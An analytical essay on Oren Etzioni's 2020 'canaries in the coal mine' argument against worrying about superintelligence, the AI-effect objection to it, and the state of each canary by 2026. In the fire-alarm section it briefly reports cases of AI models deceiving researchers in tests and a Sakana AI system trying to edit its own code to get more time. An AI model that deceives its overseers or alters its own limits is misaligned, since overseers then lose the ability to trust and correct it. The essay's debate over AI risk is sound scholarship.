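# The AI-effect objection to Oren Etzioni's "canaries in the coal mine"

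## Etzioni's argument and his four canaries

In February 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed a way to tell whether dangerous AI is near. Coal miners used to take canaries underground because gas overcame the birds before it harmed the miners, and Etzioni listed four achievements that would serve as similar early warnings about AI. He argued that until one of them happens, there is no need to worry about machines far more intelligent than people. The AI-effect objection holds that nobody would heed the warnings, because people tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, and so they would explain away each achievement.

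In this debate, human-level AI means AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Some researchers use a stricter standard. In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, for example, AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence exceeds both standards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

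### The quarrel behind the essay

In 2020, MIT Technology Review published Etzioni's essay *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, a reply to Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, who both treat superintelligence as a threat to humanity's survival. Etzioni was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, and a professor at the University of Washington.

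It also continued an exchange from 2016. In March of that year the AAAI, a scholarly society for AI, polled 193 of its fellows for Etzioni on when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that, of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni took this to show that few experts saw a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that he had not asked about a threat. Russell, a leading AI researcher, had chosen "more than 25 years" himself and was still worried. Etzioni replied that scientists should assess statements about AI risk on the basis of data. Four years later, he proposed the canaries as the data to use.

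### What each canary requires

Etzioni uses "canary" to mean a fundamental new capability that gives early warning of further breakthroughs. He gave each of the four a condition that is stricter than the canary's short name suggests.

The first canary collapses when AI can formulate its own learning problems. Etzioni's example is a teenager who wants to be independent of her parents. She decides to learn to drive, signs up for lessons, identifies parallel parking as a weakness, notices that her angle was wrong on one attempt, and applies what her instructor told her. In machine learning, people do nearly all of this for the machine. They choose the problem and gather and label the examples, and the program does the statistics at the end. In 2020, Etzioni thought AI was nowhere near formulating learning problems for itself.

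Etzioni's second canary is self-driving cars that drive at human level. He wanted limited self-driving cars on the road as soon as they reduced accidents, but he said explicitly that their deployment would not count as the canary collapsing. A good safety record on chosen routes therefore does not meet his condition. He never defines human-level driving, but his worry about unusual situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street, suggests that he meant driving that can handle any situation that arises.

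The third canary is an AI doctor. Programs could already read some medical images with superhuman accuracy, but Etzioni didn't count this because it is only a narrow part of a doctor's job. His AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications, consult other doctors and handle unanticipated circumstances across a wide range of tasks, though it would not have to pass for a human.

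The fourth canary is a substantive dialogue on a rich topic. Etzioni told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa replied that it didn't know that one. He had adapted the question from the computer scientist Hector Levesque's Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by everyday knowledge. Here "it" must be the trophy. If "large" were changed to "small", "it" would be the bag, though the grammar is the same. Etzioni used the puzzle to show how far Alexa was from real conversation, not as the test for this canary. Alexa was a poor gauge of the field even then. A commenter on a reply to the essay noted that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had raised the best machine score on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people.

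The Turing test is not one of Etzioni's canaries, though readers sometimes take it for one. A machine passes the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. Etzioni regards a pass as a sign that human-level AI has already arrived, which makes it useless as an early warning. He adds that many computer scientists expect superintelligence to follow soon after. He is therefore interested in partial versions of the test, such as the rich dialogue.

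Etzioni also rules out success at games as a canary. By 2020 AI had beaten strong human players at Go, poker and the shooter Quake, but he credited people for these wins. The team at the company DeepMind framed the problem of playing Go and designed the solution, and its program AlphaGo then ran the algorithm. He argues that such successes transfer poorly to other tasks. AlphaZero, a successor that learned world-class Go in hours, had broadened little in scope since 2017, and each new task took years of human work. He had made the same point in an earlier conference talk, where he put the human share of machine learning at 99 percent, according to MIT Technology Review.

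Etzioni's reason for this exclusion is how much of the work people did, which can be checked. That separates it from the habit it resembles, the one the AI-effect objection describes, in which a machine wins at Go and a sceptic announces that Go never needed intelligence. Etzioni bases his first canary on the same reason. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, challenged it on the facts in his *Response to Oren Etzioni* (2020), which goes through the essay passage by passage. He wrote that GPT-2's makers had given it a large part of the internet to read and little else, and that he himself had needed more spoon-feeding at school. He largely agreed with Etzioni about games, however, and considered progress there some evidence that human-level AI is coming soon, but far from conclusive.

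### The argument in steps

Etzioni does not number his premises. Set out in order, they run roughly as follows.

1. No canary has collapsed.
2. At least one canary will collapse well before human-level AI arrives.
3. After that collapse there will be "ample time" to design robust off-switches and to settle the red lines that AI must not cross.
4. Until then, talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present problems, such as AI's effect on jobs and its possible bias in criminal sentencing and credit scoring.
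5. So until a canary collapses, worry about superintelligence is a distraction.

Kokotajlo did not dispute the first premise. He agreed with Etzioni about learning problems, AI doctors and rich dialogue, and passed over self-driving cars without comment. The second premise is a forecast about the order in which technologies will appear. Kokotajlo complained that Etzioni had no more historical data for it than Bostrom had for his forecasts, and had relied on intuition. The complaint is fair, since Etzioni calls his list "illustrative rather than comprehensive" and gives no method for drawing it up. Cremer and Whittlestone later tried to supply one in *Artificial Canaries*, which they describe as the first detailed attempt to show how to identify such warning signs. Using an illustrative list also weakens the argument, because if there are canaries Etzioni did not name, the good health of his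 four does not show that all is well.

Someone could accept all of Etzioni's premises but reject his conclusion, on the grounds that the stakes are so high that even a small chance of early trouble justifies work now. Etzioni calls this argument silly and compares it to Pascal's wager. In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if the Christian God exists, because otherwise they risk an everlasting hell. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, however improbable the loss is. Etzioni answers with a god who is also improbable and who sends people to hell for every Christian act. By the same reasoning, people should avoid living as Christians, so the reasoning cannot settle how they should live.

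The reply is sound against infinite stakes. It is much weaker against stakes that are large but finite, because the expected loss then depends on the probability, which has to be estimated. Kokotajlo thought the probability was not tiny. He put the chance of human-level AI arriving soon well above the chance of a car accident today or a fire at home, risks for which people wear seatbelts and buy insurance. Neither he nor Etzioni gave a figure. Aryeh Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that there is any principled line between remote dangers worth planning for and those to ignore, and thought AI might be a borderline case.

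Etzioni also seems to misread Bostrom, as a commenter below Englander's notes pointed out. Dafoe and Russell had already quoted Bostrom in 2016 as saying that his case does not depend on a breakthrough being close. He claims that superintelligence may be catastrophic whenever it comes, and that preparing for it will take a long time. Three quarters of the fellows who answered Etzioni's own survey expected it to arrive eventually, so by his numbers that is not a remote possibility. The comparison with Pascal therefore applies only to people who would prepare because AI might come early, and not to those who would prepare because the work is slow.

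### The "ample time" premise

Waiting for a canary is safe only if the time from the first collapse to human-level AI (L) is at least as long as the time needed to prepare adequately (P). L ends at human-level AI rather than superintelligence because superintelligence may follow quickly, and Englander reads Etzioni as conceding that it would be too late to prepare once human-level AI arrives. Etzioni's policy of waiting depends on L being at least as long as P, but he gives that premise one sentence and estimates neither period.

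Kokotajlo disputes it on both L and P. He thinks L will be short because the canaries are so demanding. A doctor has to be good at many different things and at combining them, so an AI that could do the whole job would lack few human abilities. He also says that once AI can formulate its own learning problems, human-level AI is "probably very close". He thinks preparation could take several years or even many, and he calls it naive to suppose that off-switches and red lines would be enough.

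Kokotajlo goes too far when he tells Etzioni that "you yourself said" human-level AI would not be far away when canaries start collapsing. Etzioni did not say that. He called a collapse an early warning and an inflection point, and the judgement that little time would remain is Kokotajlo's own. Kokotajlo could fairly have cited the essay's opening question, which asks what would show that superintelligence is "around the corner". A sign that superintelligence is that close is hard to reconcile with a promise of ample time.

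This reflects a trade-off that applies to any list of canaries. Harder achievements are stronger evidence about human-level AI, but they come later. Etzioni himself complains that Go, an easier achievement, is weak evidence. By choosing hard ones, he made his warnings more credible but shortened L.

Kokotajlo's best-known illustration, written while Covid-19 was spreading, was an imagined person who opposes funding the US Centers for Disease Control because nobody knows when a pandemic will come, and because a local outbreak is sure to serve as a warning first. The parallel shows well enough that a reliable warning can still come too late to be useful. It is a weaker guide to AI, since health agencies can learn from past epidemics and know what laboratories and stockpiles are for. In 2020 it was much less clear what early spending on AI safety would achieve.

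The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) suggests that P could be several decades. It predicted human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but still called for work to begin, because a good outcome would probably take decades of research and coordination, as with climate change. Even the off-switch has proved contentious. Gillian Hadfield's talk *Building an Off Switch for AI* describes a 2017 paper on the subject as largely a response to people who saw no safety problem because one can always unplug the machine. In July 2026, the University of Florida (2026) published an attack by lawyers and technologists on the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress that would force companies to build such a switch into their systems. Slow legislation doesn't prove that the engineering is hard, but P includes the time it takes people to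 agree, and six years after Etzioni's essay they had not agreed on the off-switch, the simpler of its two safeguards.

Some preparation may also be useful only if it is done early. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that part of the task is to find out which of today's research paths would lead to AI that people can use safely. That knowledge helps only while researchers can still change paths, long before human-level AI is close.

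In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) put Etzioni's argument among those that rest on an illusion about time. They write that waiting for the canaries to collapse is like buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already in flames. This comparison assumes, without showing it, that the canaries would collapse too late to act. A canary is meant to work like a smoke alarm, and whether an alarm leaves time to fetch an extinguisher depends on how fast the fire spreads, which corresponds to L. Their better point is that safety methods may take longer to develop than the AI they are for, in which case even a long L would not be enough.

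Etzioni has answers to some of this. His policy needs only one canary to collapse early, and each of the four covers less than the full range of human abilities. A machine could drive as well as a person but do almost nothing else well, so the gap between the first collapse and human-level AI might well be decades. He could add that safety work goes better once engineers know what they are trying to make safe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared early work on the problem to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. They reply that the field has published a good deal in the meantime. This shows that people can do such work, but not whether it will be useful.

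Englander's notes also include a point in Etzioni's favour, that nobody could put fully self-driving cars or AI doctors into service without first solving limited versions of the safety problem, so working towards those canaries would produce some of the preparation. Englander left open whether the solutions would carry over to more general systems, and added that safety concerns might keep people from deploying a capability that already existed.

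In an October 2020 interview with Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, Etzioni said he was not suggesting complacency. The most defensible version of his view is probably that modest research should continue now and that a canary's collapse should trigger a much larger effort. Kokotajlo could accept most of that. But holding this view means giving up the claim that concern before the first collapse is only a distraction.

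Even under this milder policy, large-scale preparation starts when people accept that a canary has collapsed, which may be well after it happens. If they accept it late by some period D, the time left is L minus D, and a gap that looked ample can shrink to nothing. Etzioni and Kokotajlo disagree about L and P, and neither discusses D.

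## The AI effect and the objection built on it

AI researchers have complained about the AI effect for decades. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) defines it as people assuming that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then dropping that assumption once a machine succeeds.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the AI effect comes from Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on early user interfaces at the research centre PARC. Douglas Hofstadter cited it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), and people usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler writes in his *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", around 1970. His wording is about intelligence itself, while the popular version is about the name of a research field, which can lose a topic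 without anyone thinking less of the topic. Tesler's explanation was that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe to be unique, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the early AI history *Machines Who Think*, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, there was a "chorus of critics to say, 'That's not thinking'" (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2016). Like Tesler, she suspected that people were defending human superiority. In her memoir *This Could Be Important* (2019), she wrote that the fury they bring to the subject made her think so, although they deny it and say they worry that machines that think differently will not share human values.

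Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, pointed to a different cause. "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical," he told an interviewer, and people then regard it as just computation. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) quotes the remark and gives handwriting recognition as an example. Once it became a useful product, people decided it had never been AI. Gonçalves quotes a 1948 passage in which Alan Turing had already described the mechanism. Two people can watch the same machine and disagree about whether it is intelligent, because one of them has worked out the rules it follows. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) recounts a similar point made in 1962 by Joseph Weizenbaum, who later built the chatbot ELIZA. He described an observer who sees through a program and then calls its behaviour "merely mechanical". Weizenbaum thought the observer was right and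 the programmer had only fooled people for a while.

These two causes lead to different predictions about the canaries. If the cause is pride, people will explain away any ability that threatens it, however the machine achieves it. But people should be slower to dismiss large neural networks if the cause is understanding, because even the engineers who build them understand little of how they work. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) suggests a third cause, that people's surroundings change. Once computers reliably do a task, people no longer find it challenging or interesting, and they narrow their idea of human intelligence to what is left.

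### The example of chess

Chess is the usual example. From the mid-1960s, computer scientists called it the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists experiment on, and the historian Nathan Ensmenger describes how it became a measure of both human and computer intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The reaction was partly disappointment, even within AI. An earlier paper by Gonçalves, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), records the complaint that computer chess was mostly an achievement of computing power rather than thinking. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a more recent version, in which chess fell to "brute force rather than general cognition".

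Some critics dismissed chess as a test of machine intelligence half a century before Deep Blue. According to Gonçalves, Turing was content with chess as a first testbed until 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi pressed him. His critics found chess unimpressive because it follows rules, and they demanded mastery of language. Turing's test was partly a concession to them. Someone who shared their view could dismiss Deep Blue's win in 1997 without changing their standard for intelligence, so that dismissal would not be an example of the AI effect. Showing the effect requires finding people who thought chess required intelligence and changed their minds after a machine won, rather than comparing one group's hopes with another group's dismissals.

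Some people have also reacted in the opposite way. McCorduck quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who called AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, "humankind's first glimpse of an awesome new kind of intelligence". On the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled having Go on a personal list of things that would happen shortly before the end, and becoming "far more worried" when AlphaGo won. For that person, AlphaGo's win worked as a canary. Most of the people who describe the AI effect work in AI or write sympathetically about it, so they have more reason to remember critics than people who were won over.

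### Four reactions that look alike

Someone who shrugs at Deep Blue may be doing any of four things, and only two of them support the objection.

The mildest form of the AI effect is to withdraw the word "intelligence". A critic in The American Scholar does so openly, granting that the computer keeps performing feats that seem to show thinking, while critics "continue to insist that it is doing no such thing". Someone who holds this view of thinking can still believe that each feat brings us closer to a machine that can do everything people do, with all the dangers that might follow, and so can still treat Etzioni's canaries as warnings.

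Discounting the achievement as evidence is more serious. Suppose someone expects that only a machine close to human-level AI could become world chess champion, then learns that a fast search through possible moves was enough. They will conclude that human-level AI is hardly any closer than before. That conclusion may well be correct, and *AI Evaluation* (2014) includes the idea in its account of the AI effect, in which people stop considering tasks AI problems once machines solve them "without full-fledged intelligence". But whether or not the conclusion is correct, the achievement has failed to serve as a warning.

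A third possibility is that a sceptic raises the threshold, agreeing that a certain achievement would be a sign but asking for something harder once it happens. Etzioni's essay gives some protection against this, because anyone can compare a new demand with the conditions he published in 2020. A sceptic who holds out for those conditions is not raising the threshold, even when a machine seems to have done what the canary's short name suggests. The protection is weakest for self-driving cars, where Etzioni left the standard undefined, so a sceptic could add rare situations indefinitely and claim to be applying his standard.

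Finally, people may accept the sign and do nothing. A government could agree that human-level AI is near and still take no precautions, because they are expensive or a rival country is taking none. The result is as bad as if the canary had failed, but the canary worked and the AI effect played no part. This is a separate objection to Etzioni, who assumes that people will use the time a warning gives them.

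### Fire alarms and false alarms

The most influential essay on AI warning signs, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), is largely about why people who see a sign may still not act. In it, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event will make it socially acceptable to treat human-level AI as imminent. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

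Yudkowsky thinks the students hesitated because they feared looking foolish, not because they thought a fire was improbable. A fire alarm removes that fear because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it too, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire. Yudkowsky argues that progress in AI produces only signs like the smoke, and that people will always be able to dispute what they mean.

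His argument therefore differs from the objection in two ways. The students in his example may privately believe there is a fire, whereas the objection concerns people who do not. He also thinks much of the discounting is reasonable, and he criticises AI enthusiasts who treat all of it as unfair. But one passage comes very close to describing the AI effect. Leading scientists, he writes, will believe human-level AI is imminent only when a system impresses them in ways that "still feel magical", and the parts they know how to engineer no longer feel that way. On this account, their standard rises as they learn more, and they will not be satisfied until human-level AI has arrived.

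Yudkowsky's conclusion that there will never be a fire alarm, "Period", goes further than his argument supports. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood. Similar training might teach people to respond to an agreed AI milestone, even if the choice of milestone were somewhat arbitrary. Another commenter suggested asking machine-learning researchers to name their own fire alarms in advance, so that they would feel some discomfort if they later ignored them. Etzioni in effect did this with his list, but he committed only himself, and an alarm needs many people who have agreed to respond to it.

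Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later described another way for warnings to fail in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom many people ridiculed for claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early. Others rightly dismiss it, and the alarm is then hard to raise again, even when the technology has advanced enough to justify it.

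In the AI effect, people devalue a real achievement, whereas the Lemoine effect begins with a false alarm. Etzioni's canaries are open to both. If an enthusiast announces that a canary has collapsed when a car can drive itself around a few suburbs, critics will correctly answer that this is not what Etzioni meant. They may give the same answer out of habit years later, when it is no longer true. His strict conditions make the early announcement easier to refute, but they don't prevent the later, mistaken dismissal.

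Yudkowsky and Soares add that some warnings have already gone unheeded. They mention models from OpenAI and Anthropic that deceived researchers in tests, and a system from Sakana AI that tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. They write that people used to say they would take such events as warnings, but "the world has done nothing in response". They concede that nobody knows whether the systems were really scheming or acting out a role. People may therefore have discounted the evidence, or accepted it and done nothing, and the examples cannot show which.

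### The objection in steps

Nobody seems to have published the AI-effect objection against Etzioni's canaries by name. Reconstructed from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. A canary gives warning only if people accept its collapse as a sign that human-level AI is closer.
2. People discount achievements, or raise the threshold, once machines reach them.
3. They will do this to every canary.
4. So they will never accept that a canary has given warning.
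5. Etzioni's rule delays serious precaution until they accept one.
6. So under his rule, serious precaution never starts.

Step 1 follows from what a warning is. Step 2 is an empirical generalization about the past, and step 3 is an empirical forecast. Step 4 follows from the first three, and step 6 from steps 4 and 5. Step 5 is an interpretation of Etzioni, who wrote that worry should wait until a canary collapses, whether or not anybody accepts that it has. But his rule has no effect until people apply it, and to do that they have to judge that a collapse has happened and that it matters.

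The objection's most demanding claim is that people will discount every canary, since Etzioni needs them to accept only one. Suppose the chance that people discount any given canary is 80%, and that the four cases are independent. The chance that they discount all four is then 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%. If the chance for each is 90%, the chance for all four is about 66%, and for ten canaries it is about 35%. Etzioni called his list illustrative, so there may well be more than four. A defender of the objection should answer that the cases are not independent. If one motive, such as pride in human uniqueness, drives all the discounting, someone who discounts the AI doctor will probably discount the rich dialogue too, and the chance of discounting all four is closer to the chance of discounting one.

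"Never" is nearly as hard to defend. In an essay for the website Edge, McCorduck recalled that people hotly debated whether machines can think through the 1960s, 1970s and even the 1980s, until the answer became "Of course". She attributed the change partly to age, as a generation that based its identity on its intelligence grew too old to press the question. If she is right, people discount AI's achievements less over time, though the change may take decades.

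It also matters whose acceptance would trigger precaution. Etzioni does not say, and it need not be everyone's. One government or a few large funders could begin serious work while most commentators were still dismissive. Experts may be poor judges here. Gonçalves argues that Turing chose ordinary people to judge his test partly because he expected experts to explain away the machine's performance.

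A more modest version of the objection, without "every" or "never", is only that the delay in accepting a collapse (D) will take up much of the time between the first collapse and human-level AI (L). This version is much easier to defend, though nobody knows how long either period is.

Several writers have come close to the full objection. The closest is *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer from a question-and-answer site on AI safety. It lists achievements that many people once proposed as signs of imminent human-level AI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving cars. Machines have now reached them, but most people did not take this as a sign that human-level AI was near. According to the explainer, however, there was never wide agreement on any of these signs. Without prior agreement, the lack of alarm afterwards does not show that anyone changed their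 mind. Gonçalves applies the AI effect only to the Turing test, partly blaming it for the claim that passing the test teaches nothing about AI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy complain of doubt about progress towards general AI at "every step of the way" and criticise waiting for canaries, but in separate passages. Kokotajlo referred Etzioni to Yudkowsky's essay in 2020, but Kokotajlo's own reply was about how much time a canary would leave.

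### What experiments have found

In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published five studies, with 5,111 participants, on a phenomenon they also called the AI effect. They had noticed that conversations about AlphaGo's victories would drift to what AI could not yet do, as if people wanted to reassure themselves that nothing had changed, according to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, an article from Stanford's business school (Simmons, 2023).

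Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of them to some degree, such as using logic, using language and recognizing faces. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love, seemed distinctively human. Ratings from 200 participants confirmed the division. The participants rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, by a small margin on the shared ones and a large margin on the distinctive ones.

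In the main test, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Later studies examined whether people were simply responding to something humanlike, or giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, merely mentioning advances in AI produced the effect.

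Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes that AI shares, but people did not. "They didn't say logic is less central to human nature," Santoro told Simmons. This result matters more for the objection, because Tesler and McCorduck described people devaluing what machines can do. Logic does matter relatively less if love and humour matter more, as a defender of the objection could point out, but that is a much weaker effect than deciding that logic never required intelligence.

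The studies also asked participants to judge what is essential to being human, whereas the objection is about what counts as intelligence or what would show that human-level AI is near. Someone could think love is more central to humanity than logic and still find a machine's mastery of logic alarming. Participants read about AI in general, not about an achievement they had earlier named as a sign of human-level AI, and they read it before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by AI's advances.

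Related research suggests that people do not always respond to capable machines by distinguishing humans from them more sharply. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill found that when virtual assistants and robots show social and emotional abilities, people attribute a humanlike mind to them. Their view of real people then shifts towards their view of the machines, and they see other people as less human.

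To test step 2 directly, researchers would ask people how strongly a particular achievement would indicate that human-level AI is near, then ask the same people again after a machine had managed it. They would also have to record what people had learned in between about how the machine did it, since that might be a good reason for them to change their minds. Nobody seems to have run such a test.

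## What has happened to each canary since 2020

By December 2026 one of Etzioni's canaries had collapsed, because AI could hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic. AI systems had also partly met his conditions for the AI doctor and for formulating learning problems. Self-driving cars had a better injury record than human drivers on the roads they used, but he had asked for more. People reacted differently to each development. The reaction most like the AI effect came from experts on the Winograd schemas, which Etzioni had used only as an illustration.

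### Dialogue

Etzioni's condition mentions Alexa, but he was plainly using it to stand for AI assistants in general. On that reading, the canary collapsed within about four years. At the end of 2023 he told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the biggest surprise was the emergence of general tools, which he likened to a search engine "which you can talk to about anything". In 2020 Alexa could not advise him about a suitcase, whereas in early 2026 he told GeekWire he was frustrated that ChatGPT had given him step-by-step instructions instead of doing the job itself.

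*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a better-known result. Its 284 participants took turns as interrogators. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes said which was the person. Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Without the persona, the figure fell to 36%. For ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, it was 23%.

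If Etzioni's essay is read literally, this result would mean that human-level AI has arrived. But in an October 2020 interview with Stanford HAI, he agreed that the Turing test, as people usually run it, measures human gullibility. He said a true test would be "careful and methodical and comprehensive", and he would start it with the whole SAT, the American college entrance exam, before any chat about films or the weather. In the 2025 experiment, the median game was eight messages long. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. So a sceptic who says that GPT-4.5 has not passed the real Turing test may be applying a standard that Etzioni stated more than four years earlier. The result also does little to show that the dialogue canary has collapsed, because small talk is not a rich topic.

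The pass drew little attention. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) cites the writer Deni Ellis Béchard, who remarked that "the achievement barely made the news" and saw this as a sign that the goalposts for intelligence keep moving. The lack of coverage is consistent with his view, but also with editors thinking that five minutes of chat proves little, or that by 2025 their readers already knew how well chatbots converse.

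### The Winograd schemas

Etzioni's puzzle for Alexa came from a test on which machines had improved very quickly. In a 2016 contest, no program did much better than chance. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first program to beat chance got 57% right in 2018. By November 2019, a team at Etzioni's own institute (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues) had reached 90.1%, so the 71% that a commenter credited to GPT-2 in 2020 was already out of date. In *WinoGrande* (2019), the team used the trophy sentence as their first example and thanked Etzioni for feedback, so he presumably knew that Alexa was far behind the field.

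Sakaguchi and colleagues doubted what their score meant, because test questions often contain accidental clues. In one example, a monkey loves to play with the balls but ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A program can choose the balls by matching "loves" with "exciting", without knowing anything about play. The team therefore paid online workers to write new problems and kept the 53,000 that other workers found clear. They used a language model to turn most of these into lists of numbers, and had 64 simple classifiers guess the answers from the numbers alone. The team marked a problem for removal if at least three quarters of the guesses were right, because it probably contained a clue. Repeating this left 12,282 problems. On the new test, people scored 94%, and the best programs scored between 59% and 79%, depending on how much training data they had.

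The programs soon closed most of this gap too. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) mentions a system that scored 91.2% on WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a score of 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given only a few examples of the task.

Step 2 of the objection describes experts who think a task needs intelligence until a machine succeeds at it. There is a clear record of this for the Winograd schemas, but not for chess. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who developed the test with Levesque, recall with their co-authors that in 2011 it still seemed reasonable to suppose that a machine would need common sense to resolve the pronouns. After machines resolved them, Davis, Morgenstern and their co-authors concluded that this assumption was a mistake and that success is not a stand-in for common sense, "let alone for intelligence".

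Kocijan and colleagues do, however, cite research in which programs that chose the right answer could not pick out the correct explanation for it. They also complain that WinoGrande kept some bad questions, such as one about square tablecloths that states its own answer. Several of their peers had warned them before any machine did well. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, whose book had made Tesler's remark famous, wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Hofstadter already held this view, so his later scepticism is not an example of the AI effect, whereas Davis and Morgenstern did revise their view. Kocijan and colleagues extend their caution to ChatGPT, which was new when they wrote, but their evidence does not cover the systems of 2026.

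### The AI doctor

In June 2025 Microsoft announced MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosis, in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. The company had turned difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulations in which the system had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. MAI-DxO was right 85.5% of the time, compared with about 20% for physicians who worked through cases of the same kind.

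This is much closer to Etzioni's condition than reading scans is. But the comparison gives the machine an advantage, because the physicians had to work without the reference books and colleagues they would normally consult. The journal also tends to publish unusual cases, which a generalist seldom sees and would normally refer to a specialist.

Etzioni's AI doctor would also have to consult other doctors and cope with unforeseen circumstances. A simulated patient cannot abandon a treatment halfway or turn up with a problem the case writer never thought of. The study tested diagnosis, but doctors also treat patients and follow them up over months. The condition is therefore partly met. Kokotajlo's prediction that an AI doctor would lack few human abilities remains untested, because MAI-DxO does only part of a doctor's job.

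Microsoft's own reaction was the reverse of the AI effect. It used the word "superintelligence" in the title of its announcement to describe a system that does one part of one profession's work. Such claims can trigger the Lemoine effect.

### Self-driving cars

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The company has found in its own analyses that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas.

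Etzioni, however, worried about atypical situations and did not make a lower accident rate his test. One such situation arose in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

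One accident can't settle whether driverless cars drive as well as people, and Waymo's software is different from Cruise's. Stronger evidence that the cars don't yet match human drivers is that Waymo's taxis carry passengers only in areas the company has prepared for, while a person with a licence can drive through a town they have never seen. The canary has not collapsed as Etzioni described it, although the cars have made a lot of progress on city streets.

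The philosopher John Etchemendy, who interviewed Etzioni for Stanford HAI, foresaw part of the reaction. He worried that a jury would give more weight to a recording of a mistake that an attentive person would have avoided than to statistics showing that the cars were far safer. Etzioni shared the worry. This kind of reaction may have contributed to California's decision about Cruise, though the regulator also accused the company of misrepresenting how safe its cars were. Neither reason has much to do with the AI effect, because a critic of driverless cars can still believe that driving takes intelligence and say that the cars don't yet have enough of it.

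### Formulating learning problems

Etzioni told Stanford HAI that this was probably the most interesting of his canaries, and Etchemendy thought it was the best. Etzioni also described it more technically there than in his essay. He said the program would choose what to learn, label the data and formulate the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training.

AI agents can now do some of the work that Etzioni credited to people in 2020. In an early example, *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play the video game Minecraft. At each stage the model proposed a task suited to the items and skills it already had, wrote code to do it, and revised the code when it failed. The system stored the code that worked and reused it in later tasks.

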